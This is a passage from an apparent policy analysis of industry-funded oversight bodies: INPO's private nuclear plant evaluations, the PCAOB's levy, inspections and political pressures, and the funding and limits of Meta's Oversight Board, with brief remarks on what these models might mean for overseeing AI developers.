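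The members also elect INPO's board of directors, which approves the dues every year and chooses the chief executive. In 2007 the board had 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A council of outsiders, such as scientists and business executives, gives advice but has no vote. The companies INPO audits could therefore cut its budget or replace its chief executive. They also help write its standards, so they could ask for easier ones.

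### How a plant gets its score

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, have usually involved 18 to 25 specialists. INPO makes smaller visits between full reviews, with larger teams for plants that are doing badly. The teams examine the plant's maintenance, engineering, fire protection and many other tasks, and they watch its operators deal with emergencies in a simulator. They also judge the plant's safety culture, meaning whether managers and workers put safety first in practice.

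Many of INPO's inspectors work for other nuclear companies. INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. It also expected to borrow some 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from another plant is hard to fool because he or she knows the usual shortcuts, and, unlike most journal reviewers, sees the work itself. But the manager also has a reason to be lenient, because people from the industry will soon inspect his or her own plant.

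At the end, the plant receives a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety is substantially reduced). The scores grew out of a 1983 workshop where INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for each plant, including INPO's own judgement of the plant's overall performance. The executives wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with INPO's standards, and INPO later turned the judgement into a number. By 2007 no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

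INPO tells the company's chief executive the result in person at a closing meeting. Its team often adds impressions it can't yet prove, such as a sense that managers are becoming complacent. A plant manager might play down a bad written report, but a chief executive who has heard the result face to face can't plausibly claim ignorance and has the power to spend money on the problem.

Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data and send its managers a summary twice a quarter. The weakest plants need a recovery plan, with help from INPO and the rest of the industry. INPO also studies accidents and near-misses at other plants. After the more serious ones, it issues recommendations that every member must act on, and teams on later visits check that members have done so.

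If a company resists, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors. The company may also have to appear before INPO's board, which includes executives of other nuclear companies. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, but that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance.

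The private evaluations have financial consequences through insurance. This idea has since attracted people who want to discipline AI developers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures many of INPO's members collectively, receives the evaluation reports and looks for problems that might affect whether it can insure a plant. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge. It is unclear how much a bad score raises a plant's premium.

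### The public regulator behind INPO

INPO can work in private partly because the NRC inspects the same plants by law. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules and can penalise it if it doesn't. INPO looks at the plant more broadly and uses standards that often go beyond the rules. If INPO discovers a violation that the company must report to the NRC, it tells the company to report it. If the company doesn't, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

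In 1991 GAO examined whether the NRC was using INPO as a substitute for its own oversight. The NRC had access to INPO's evaluation reports, but GAO found no evidence that it relied on them instead of conducting its own inspections. However, the NRC had sometimes decided not to warn the industry about a safety problem because INPO had already issued a warning.

INPO and the NRC work together more closely on training. A separate accrediting board, which INPO supports but does not direct, decides whether a plant's training programmes are good enough, and the NRC recognises the value of its decisions in meeting federal training rules. In 2007 each of the board's panels had five members, and no more than two could come from nuclear companies. Outsiders therefore had a majority on these panels, though they do not have one on INPO's own board.

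The NRC is now preparing to do less inspection itself. According to an NRC staff paper, a presidential order required it to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right, but with fewer NRC inspections the public would depend more on INPO, whose findings it can't read.

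### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

American reactors run much better than they did when INPO began. INPO's own 2007 report gives these figures:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | none at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | high | one-seventh of the 1980s level |
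| Rate of industrial accidents | high | one-seventh of the 1980s level |

INPO chose these measures, and some reflect efficiency more than safety. But the changes are large, and emergency shutdowns are a standard measure of reactor safety because each one means something has gone wrong.

No American reactor has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island. With 94 reactors over 47 years, that is roughly 4,400 reactor-years. If the risk of a meltdown had been much above 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, there would probably have been at least one. This is evidence about the whole system, not INPO alone.

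Every company joined INPO, so there are no American reactors outside it to compare with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Camacho mentions a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Such a model can show that the claim is plausible, but its result depends on what the researchers assumed about how INPO changes a plant.

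Changes of ownership may also explain part of the improvement. From around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which lost money whenever a reactor was idle. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold and unsold reactors and found that safety improved after the sales. Both groups belonged to INPO, so membership could not explain the difference.

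That finding is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. In *Comment*, Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms. Even if she is right, much of the improvement since the early 1980s may have come before the sales.

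INPO's campaigns against particular faults may not provide better evidence, because INPO starts them when a number looks unusually bad, and such numbers often fall again anyway. Around 2003, for example, emergency shutdowns caused by faulty generators rose to about five a year across the industry, from an average of two. INPO began special visits in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved. The generator problems later returned, and INPO resumed monitoring in 2016.

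INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Regular INPO evaluations and NRC inspections had not prevented it. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which its teams are supposed to judge. It then issued recommendations to the whole industry, and by 2007 it reported that every American plant had implemented them.

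INPO therefore probably deserves some of the credit for safer reactors, because its teams find specific faults and return to see whether the company has fixed them. Nobody has shown how much credit it deserves, partly because confidentiality prevents researchers from testing whether a plant's score predicts its later accidents, or whether INPO is more lenient with the companies whose executives sit on its board.

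### Why the dependent body may have done more

The industry that INPO inspects pays for and governs it, and the public can read almost none of its findings. Yet INPO may have changed conduct more than the IAEA has. The IAEA has many more sponsors, as well as legal rights of inspection and a route to the Security Council, but it still can't get into Iran's damaged facilities.

Much of the explanation is what the audited parties want. A reactor owner doesn't want a meltdown, whether at its own plant or a neighbour's. Safety work also often pays for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If so, preventing one would cover a single reactor's share of INPO's budget for about nine years. Place has an interest in making INPO look like good value, but the companies he advises can check the figure against their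 own accounts.

A government that is secretly developing nuclear weapons gains from deceiving its inspectors, and other countries can't replace its leaders or cancel its insurance. INPO's private meetings with the person in charge would achieve very little with such a government. The IAEA also does most of its work in countries that don't want a bomb, and the absence of a scandal there doesn't show whether it has changed anyone's behaviour.

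Secrecy probably helps INPO work with members that are willing to cooperate. Their managers can admit a mistake without it being reported in the press, and members agree to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. But secrecy would also protect the industry if INPO became too lenient. People who live near a plant can't see its score, so they have to trust that the executives on INPO's board worry more about an accident than about the cost of preventing one.

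It is not yet clear whether that fear is still strong enough to make new companies join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Another hoped to join that year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit to rules designed for large plants. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor developers, and insurers may push others to join. A startup that stays outside pays nothing towards the system, but an accident at its reactor could still shut down every member's plants.

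## The American board that inspects company auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must help pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit their accounts. Unlike nuclear reactor owners, who could leave INPO, listed companies can't refuse to pay, and they have no vote on who runs the board. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud that its auditor had failed to stop.

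Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and the PCAOB then checks the auditor's work. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the accounting firms' clients, so the firms have little financial influence over it. This funding arrangement has not protected the PCAOB from the federal government, which controls its budget and membership.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Congress made audits of listed companies compulsory after the stock market crash of 1929. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a 1933 hearing at which a senator asked who audited the auditors and an accountant replied, "Our conscience."

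Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. Andersen earned about $25 million a year for the audit and $27 million for other services, and it expected its income from Enron to double to about $100 million. While auditing the 1997 accounts, Andersen's staff found $51 million of problems, and correcting them would have cut Enron's income for that year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron refused to correct them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway.

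Andersen's staff may not have thought this was dishonest. Accounting involves many judgements, such as how much a long-term contract is worth, and POGO cites researchers who argue that self-interest biases these judgements even when people try to be fair. The career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, depended on keeping Enron happy.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Employees of its auditor, Andersen, had shredded documents about their work for the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

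Andersen had an excellent reputation to protect, but it was still not strict enough with Enron. Andersen's collapse left only four very large accounting firms, which collected 69 per cent of all audit fees in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). A regulator would now find it hard to shut down one of them, because many large companies would struggle to find a new auditor.

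### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

A second accounting scandal, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, followed Enron's collapse and pushed Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Enron's collapse alone might not have been enough to change the law.

The Act set up the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation under the SEC, the American markets regulator. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a federal report on artificial intelligence, the PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and punishes misconduct. Its penalties include fines and bans on auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members, exactly two of whom must be certified accountants.

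The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The public report describes serious faults but doesn't name the client. Criticisms of how the firm manages quality overall stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

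The PCAOB has more than 500 inspectors, who examine between 220 and 230 firms a year. At the end of 2025, 1,444 firms were registered with it, but 60 per cent of them did no audits that the PCAOB oversees, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms didn't do audits* (2026). The inspections therefore cover a larger share of the firms that do such audits than the total number registered suggests.

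The Act also limits what else an auditor may sell to a listed company that it audits. It bans, among other things:

- bookkeeping
- designing the company's financial computer systems
- valuing its assets
- running its internal audit
- acting as its managers or recruiting them
- giving it legal or investment advice

An auditor may not design the accounting system of a company it audits, because it would then be checking its own work. It can still sell the company tax advice and some other services if the company's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves them in advance.

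This removes only part of the conflict of interest. Even if Andersen had sold Enron nothing but the audit, it would still have risked losing $25 million a year by refusing to approve the accounts.

Congress tried to weaken the remaining conflict by giving the job of hiring the auditor to the audit committee rather than the company's executives. Committee members can't take other fees from the company. The partner who leads the audit must step down from that role after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client.

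Executives still have some influence over who audits them. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The chairs consult inspection reports when they assess an auditor, but they also give meaningful weight to informal discussions with the company's managers. POGO would consider having a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurer assign auditors instead, much as Gujarat's regulator does for factories.

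### How the levy works

The PCAOB's main income is a levy called the accounting support fee. Congress originally imposed it only on listed companies and investment funds (SEC, 2011), but brokers and dealers in securities now pay a share too. The accounting firms pay only registration and annual fees.

A company's bill depends on its market value, meaning the total value of its shares:

bill = F × m / M

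where F is the total that listed companies and funds must pay that year, m is the company's average market value over the previous year and M is the combined value of all the companies and funds that pay. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and neither do investment funds worth $500 million or less. Larger funds count at one-tenth of their value in both m and M, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

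In 2026, F is $280.3 million. Suppose that M is $70 trillion, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A manufacturer worth $7 billion would then owe one ten-thousandth of F, or $28,030, which the PCAOB would round to $28,000. An investment fund of the same size would owe $2,800, and a technology company worth $3.5 trillion would owe about $14 million.

This bill would be a minor expense for the manufacturer. Companies paid their own auditors an average of $3.36 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen, though a few very large companies raise that average. In the levy's early years, just under two-thirds of the companies billed owed $1,000 or less, and the 1,000 largest owed 87 per cent of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

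Because the formula sets each company's bill, a company can't lower its bill by complaining after its auditor receives a harsh inspection report, or by having friends at the PCAOB. If one company successfully disputes its bill, the others don't have to pay more.

A company that refuses to pay soon has trouble with its own auditor. PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* sets out what happens:

1. Payment is due 30 days after the PCAOB sends the invoice. Interest of 6 per cent a year then starts to build up.
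2. While the bill is overdue, no registered firm may sign an audit opinion stating that the company's accounts are sound. The auditor must first establish that the company has paid, though it can take the company's word for it.
3. If the company urgently needs the opinion for a filing with the SEC, or to issue securities, its auditor can sign once and notify the PCAOB. The exception lasts no more than 15 business days.
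4. After 60 days the PCAOB can send a second invoice by certified mail. After 90 days it can report the company to the SEC, since federal securities law makes payment compulsory.

A company that disputes the calculation can petition for a correction, and its auditor can keep signing in the meantime.

The second step makes the levy so effective because a listed company can't do without an audit, so the PCAOB rarely needs to go to court to collect. A similar levy on another industry would work as well only if its companies also needed something the audit body could withhold. Several people have suggested copying the PCAOB for artificial intelligence, where no industry-wide requirement of this kind exists yet.

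The PCAOB can't set the total alone. Each year it sends the SEC its plans, receives guidance and submits a draft budget. The SEC replies with a "passback" letter, the PCAOB votes on a final budget, and the SEC decides whether to approve the budget and the levy. For 2026 this took from March 2025 until 22 January 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). A federal government shutdown had delayed the SEC's letter, so the PCAOB began the year without an approved budget.

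The levy gives the PCAOB a reliable income, but the board can't collect extra to save for hard times or build an endowment. It must put any excess in escrow and use it to reduce the next year's levy.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 34 per cent of the company audits it inspected in 2021, 40 per cent in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The 2024 rate at the American arms of the four largest firms was 20 per cent. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. For example, an auditor might have accepted a company's estimate of its unsold stock without testing the assumptions behind it.

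A company's accounts can be correct even if its auditor never checked them properly, so these rates don't measure how often auditors approve incorrect accounts. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the ones they examine. Stricter inspection could explain some of the rise from 2021 to 2023.

Deficiency rates in audits of brokers and dealers fell in 2025, mostly because of improvements at the largest firms, according to Accounting Today. The same uncertainty applies to this decline, especially since the PCAOB's leadership changed that year.

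### Whether inspections improve audits

Researchers can't compare inspected American audit firms with similar uninspected ones, because the law covers every firm that audits listed companies. Some have found a comparison group abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States can use an auditor in their home country, and some governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect those auditors.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the coming year and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

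Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how well their courts protect investors. But Lamoreaux found the same pattern in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so differences in local oversight are unlikely to explain all of it. Auditors may also be issuing more warnings just to protect themselves, although the signs of less manipulation make this less likely.

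Inspections seem to improve audits that the PCAOB never examines. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) covers companies in 55 countries that used a PCAOB-registered auditor but did not list their shares in the United States. The quality of their audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, beyond any effect of expecting an inspection. Auditors would not have produced this result by tidying up only the files that inspectors were likely to read.

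DeFond and Lennox (2017) compared inspection reports within the United States. They studied audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm later declared more of its clients' controls inadequate. It correctly criticized more of the clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors. The firm's fees also rose, which suggests it was doing more work.

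The design compares changes at the same firm with changes at other firms over the same years, so it accounts for lasting differences between firms and for trends that affect all of them. It doesn't rule out other reasons a firm might have improved after a bad report, such as a lawsuit.

Investors also appear to trust inspected accounts more. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used the fact that inspections began to affect different companies at different times. They measured how strongly share prices reacted when companies announced unexpectedly high or low profits, which should move prices less if investors doubt the figures. As the economists had predicted, the reactions became stronger once the new regime covered a company. This is evidence of investors' trust, which could be misplaced.

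None of these studies is as strong as Gujarat's randomised trial, but their results point the same way across different companies and measures. They test only one part of the Gujarat reform, checking the auditors. Companies chose and paid the auditors in both the inspected and uninspected groups, so the studies suggest that checking helps even when the client pays. They can't show how much better the audits would be if someone else hired the auditors.

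### The KPMG leak

Inspections are much less useful if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in its inspections when it hired a PCAOB employee in 2015. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. A second employee followed him to KPMG. A third, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the lists for the next two years. KPMG staff used the lists to review their work on the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

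A KPMG partner reported the leak within the firm in 2017, and federal prosecutors charged six people the following year. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts in an SEC order and agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. The order also covered cheating by many KPMG auditors on internal training exams, according to POGO. The PCAOB later brought cases over shared exam answers against KPMG's Australian affiliate, involving more than 1,100 employees, and PricewaterhouseCoopers' Canadian affiliate, involving more than 1,200. Some of the Australian tests were about professional independence.

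The levy did nothing to prevent the leak, because KPMG's influence came from jobs rather than money. Inspectors need experience with large audits, which they get mainly at large accounting firms, and those firms are also the main employers who will pay for that experience later. A good inspection result in those years could also have meant only that KPMG had fixed the files it knew would be inspected. The surprise back-checks by engineering colleges in Gujarat were less open to influence through jobs and to advance preparation.

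### Why the levy doesn't protect the PCAOB from politics

Congress originally gave the PCAOB's members strong protection from dismissal. The SEC could remove a member only for serious misconduct or a similar reason, and the president could remove the SEC's own commissioners only for good cause. A campaign group challenged this arrangement, along with a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It left the PCAOB and its levy in place, but the SEC can now dismiss a member for any reason.

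The SEC has used this power under both parties. It removed the PCAOB's chair in June 2021, a few months after Joe Biden became president. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* says that a change of members with a new administration "is nothing new".

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. A special procedure let the Senate pass the bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions were mainly about the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that the PCAOB provision did not qualify, so the final law left it out. Congress could try again to abolish the board with an ordinary bill.

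Erica Williams, who had chaired the PCAOB since 2022, left in July 2025, three months after Paul Atkins took over the SEC. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members, leaving only one member from the previous board. The new chair, Jim Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, another of the four largest accounting firms, according to SEC (2026). He knows how audits work, but he now oversees his former firm. Another new member, Mark Calabria, was working in the White House budget office when the SEC appointed him.

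The SEC cut the PCAOB's budget at about the same time. The 2025 figures below come from *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025* (Bramwell, 2024), and the 2026 figures come from SEC (2026).

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 399.7 | 362.1 |
| Total levy | 374.9 | 306.0 |
| Levy on listed companies and funds | 346.1 | 280.3 |
| Levy on brokers and dealers | 28.8 | 25.7 |

The PCAOB's 2026 budget was 9.4 per cent lower than its 2025 budget, but only 3.7 per cent lower than its expected 2025 spending, according to PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent. In October, the PCAOB had proposed a cut of 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). It also planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026. Staff account for about three-quarters of its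 spending, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, so any large budget cut will eventually reduce the number of inspectors.

Automatic cuts to federal spending apply to the PCAOB, although taxpayers don't fund it. The White House budget office decided that the PCAOB must hold back 5.7 per cent of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. The money becomes available the following year, so the cut mostly delays spending.

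Atkins argues that the levy works like a tax on companies and that the SEC must stop the PCAOB from imposing excessive burdens. He has a point, because companies can't refuse to pay and someone has to limit what the PCAOB charges. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, defended the larger 2025 budget by comparing it with the $120 trillion value of American capital markets (Crenshaw, in *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget*). Her comparison shows that the budget is small relative to those markets, but it doesn't show that the last $40 million did any good.

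Nothing in the SEC's stated reasons suggests that it was punishing the PCAOB for a particular inspection. But a future SEC that wanted to could send the same budget letter with the same reasons, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell the difference.

The PCAOB's work has changed along with its leaders. It brought fewer enforcement cases in 2025 than in 2024. In August 2025 it proposed a one-year delay to a new standard on how accounting firms manage the quality of their audits, and Logothetis later reopened parts of the standard for comment, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). In a statement on the 2026 budget, one board member complained that the PCAOB's standard-setting had stalled and argued that this was a reason to cut more staff (PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*).

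In March 2026 the SEC began hiring for its own group to investigate violations of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer. There is a reasonable case for this, because the PCAOB must by law keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant says that accounting firms drag them out to delay bad publicity. But the PCAOB has not withdrawn from enforcement. On 10 November it reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

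Later that month the PCAOB approved a plan for its work until 2030 and a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board intends to aim its enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This would concentrate a shrinking budget on the cases that have hurt investors most. But bad audits can take years to do visible harm. Andersen approved Enron's 1997 accounts more than three years before the company collapsed.

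## Meta's Oversight Board and other boards that companies created

A company can create and pay for its own overseer even if no law requires it to. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did so in 2019, when it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust. The trust pays for the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board's best-known case concerned the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts.

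Meta can't reclaim the money already in the Oversight Board's trust, but the board depends on Meta choosing to add more. The PCAOB's funding is more secure because the law requires companies to pay its levy. Google and Axon, which makes Tasers, each created an ethics board with even less protection, and neither board lasted.

### How the money reaches the Board

Most private trusts benefit particular people. Meta used a type of trust, allowed by Delaware law, that serves a purpose instead and need not spend its money by a fixed date (Business Law Today, 2019). The trust's purpose is to fund and protect independent decisions about content on online platforms.

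The trust's current agreement, which the Oversight Board (2026) publishes, puts several steps between Meta and the people who judge it:

1. Meta pays money into the trust, and a trust company invests it.
2. Between three and six individual trustees decide how much to pass on to Oversight Board LLC, a company that the trust owns and the trustees manage.
3. The LLC employs the staff and signs contracts with the Board's members.
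4. The members choose cases and decide them.

A member's contract is with the LLC, so Meta can't end it. The LLC's managers can end it if the trustees consent, but the managers and trustees are the same people, so requiring consent adds little protection. The charter protects members better because it lets the trustees remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), a report on the company's public consultation, says the final charter gave the trust this removal power after people worried that Facebook would hold it.

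Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve for three years and can be reappointed twice. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, a committee of the Board proposes new members. Meta therefore has no direct say over who replaces a departing member.

### The powers Meta kept

Meta has much more control over the trustees. It appoints them and chooses their chair. A trustee's first term lasts two years, and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and at the start of each renewed term. The published agreement gives the length of this second period as "sixtwelve (612) months", which looks like an unfinished edit from six to twelve. If twelve is correct, Meta can dismiss a trustee without cause during half of each three-year term.

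Oversight Board trustees earn $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, so a trustee who wants to keep the job has a reason to avoid annoying Meta. Trustees don't decide cases, but they control the Board's budget and its members' contracts. According to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*, the trustees have included a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. People with careers like these have reputations to protect and could probably afford to lose the job, but Meta could choose a different kind of person to succeed them.

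Meta can now remove the trust's chair from that role without a reason, but only if a majority of the other trustees agree. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), the company could do so only if the chair broke its rules and the trust company consented.

Meta also wrote the original charter, which sets out what the Board may hear. Changing the charter now takes the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board's members, so neither Meta nor the Board can change the Board's remit alone. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the trust agreement and the LLC agreement prevail over the charter in a conflict. The rule against removing members for their decisions would therefore be safer in the trust agreement than in the charter.

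### What the Board has changed

The Board, which had 20 members in July 2026, makes binding decisions about individual posts. It also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt (Oversight Board, 2026).

The Board used both powers in two cases from September 2026. One concerned a fake video that imitated a Scottish politician's face and voice to make him appear to say something about refugees. Meta had left it up, partly because none of its trusted partners had flagged it and it didn't appear to interfere directly with voting. The Board found that the video broke Meta's rules on hate speech. The other case concerned a doctored interview that mocked a Muslim activist who taught people about menstrual health. Meta's systems had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that the Board ordered Meta to remove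 both videos and recommended broader rules on manipulated images, and that Meta had 60 days to respond to the recommendation.

The Board has issued rulings of this kind on a tiny fraction of the millions of requests users have sent it, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

The Board looks for cases that could affect many users or that raise important questions about Meta's policies, so its reversal rate doesn't show how often Meta gets ordinary decisions wrong. The PCAOB's inspection results have the same weakness.

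The Board's recommendations could have a larger effect, since one policy change can apply to millions of posts. The Board has made more than 300, and Meta has implemented 75 per cent of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Engadget describes the 75 per cent more cautiously, as the share on which Meta agreed to make at least some changes. The count is the Board's own, and the percentage gives a small clarification the same weight as a major reform.

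Much of the problem may also remain after Meta accepts a recommendation. In 2024, Meta followed some of the Board's advice on AI by agreeing to change how it labels AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. But the fake video of the Scottish politician still had no label, because the uploader hadn't declared that it was made with AI.

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, credits the Board with expanding freedom of expression and improving public understanding of Meta's systems, but the Board is not a neutral judge of its own work. In a stronger test, outsiders would check how many posts Meta had handled correctly in random samples from before and after it adopted a recommendation, which would require Meta to supply the data.

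### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. He also said Meta would relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that earlier moderation had led to too much censorship.

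Meta made these changes without the Board's input, and a co-chair later said they had come as a "surprise", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. A coalition of campaigners and fact-checkers called on the members to resign together, arguing that the Board had no real power. The Board replied that it would examine the new policies through its cases and recommendations, and in April it criticised Meta for acting "hastily".

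Whether the new policies were better is a separate question from whether the Board should have had a say in them. The trust worked in one sense, because the Board kept its money and could criticise Meta in public. But Meta writes the policies that the Board applies. If the Board orders Meta to remove a post under a rule, Meta can obey and then drop the rule. A legislature can similarly change the law after a court ruling, but voters can remove the legislators.

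The Board can have more influence when it learns of a plan early. In September 2026 it commented on Meta's plan to test Community Notes in 16 countries outside the United States. The Board saw advantages for free expression but warned of risks, according to *Meta* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

### The Board's money and remit in 2026

Meta has announced its funding in instalments, and the latest is by far the smallest.

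| Year announced | Meta's commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| 2026 | $13 million |

The first figure comes from Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) and the second from the Oversight Board's announcement. The last two come from Channel NewsAsia's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

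In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Its unnamed sources said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. It is unclear how the cuts fit with Meta's promise of at least $30 million a year. Meta may have been paying more than the minimum, or the two sides may have agreed to change the terms.

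The $13 million that followed in May was meant to secure the Board's work through 2028, but it is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year. The trust protects only money it has received, and an unnamed source told Engadget that Meta had at one point paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028.

Meta can also weaken the Board by giving it less to do. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's announcement of the new money, co-chair Paolo Carozza said Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and answer questions about them. He also praised Meta's leadership in supporting the Board, which is a normal way to thank a donor but would be awkward for an auditor thanking a client.

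The Board is looking for a role beyond Meta. In July 2026 it reported that leading AI models might be restricting free expression, which Bell describes as an attempt to extend its influence (*The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026). In October it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). Others have suggested that AI companies copy its methods. *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press) argues that publishing decisions allows the public to criticise them and helps to show that an overseer has avoided capture. Published decisions let outsiders judge the Board's reasoning, but don't show them which questions Meta chose not to send it.

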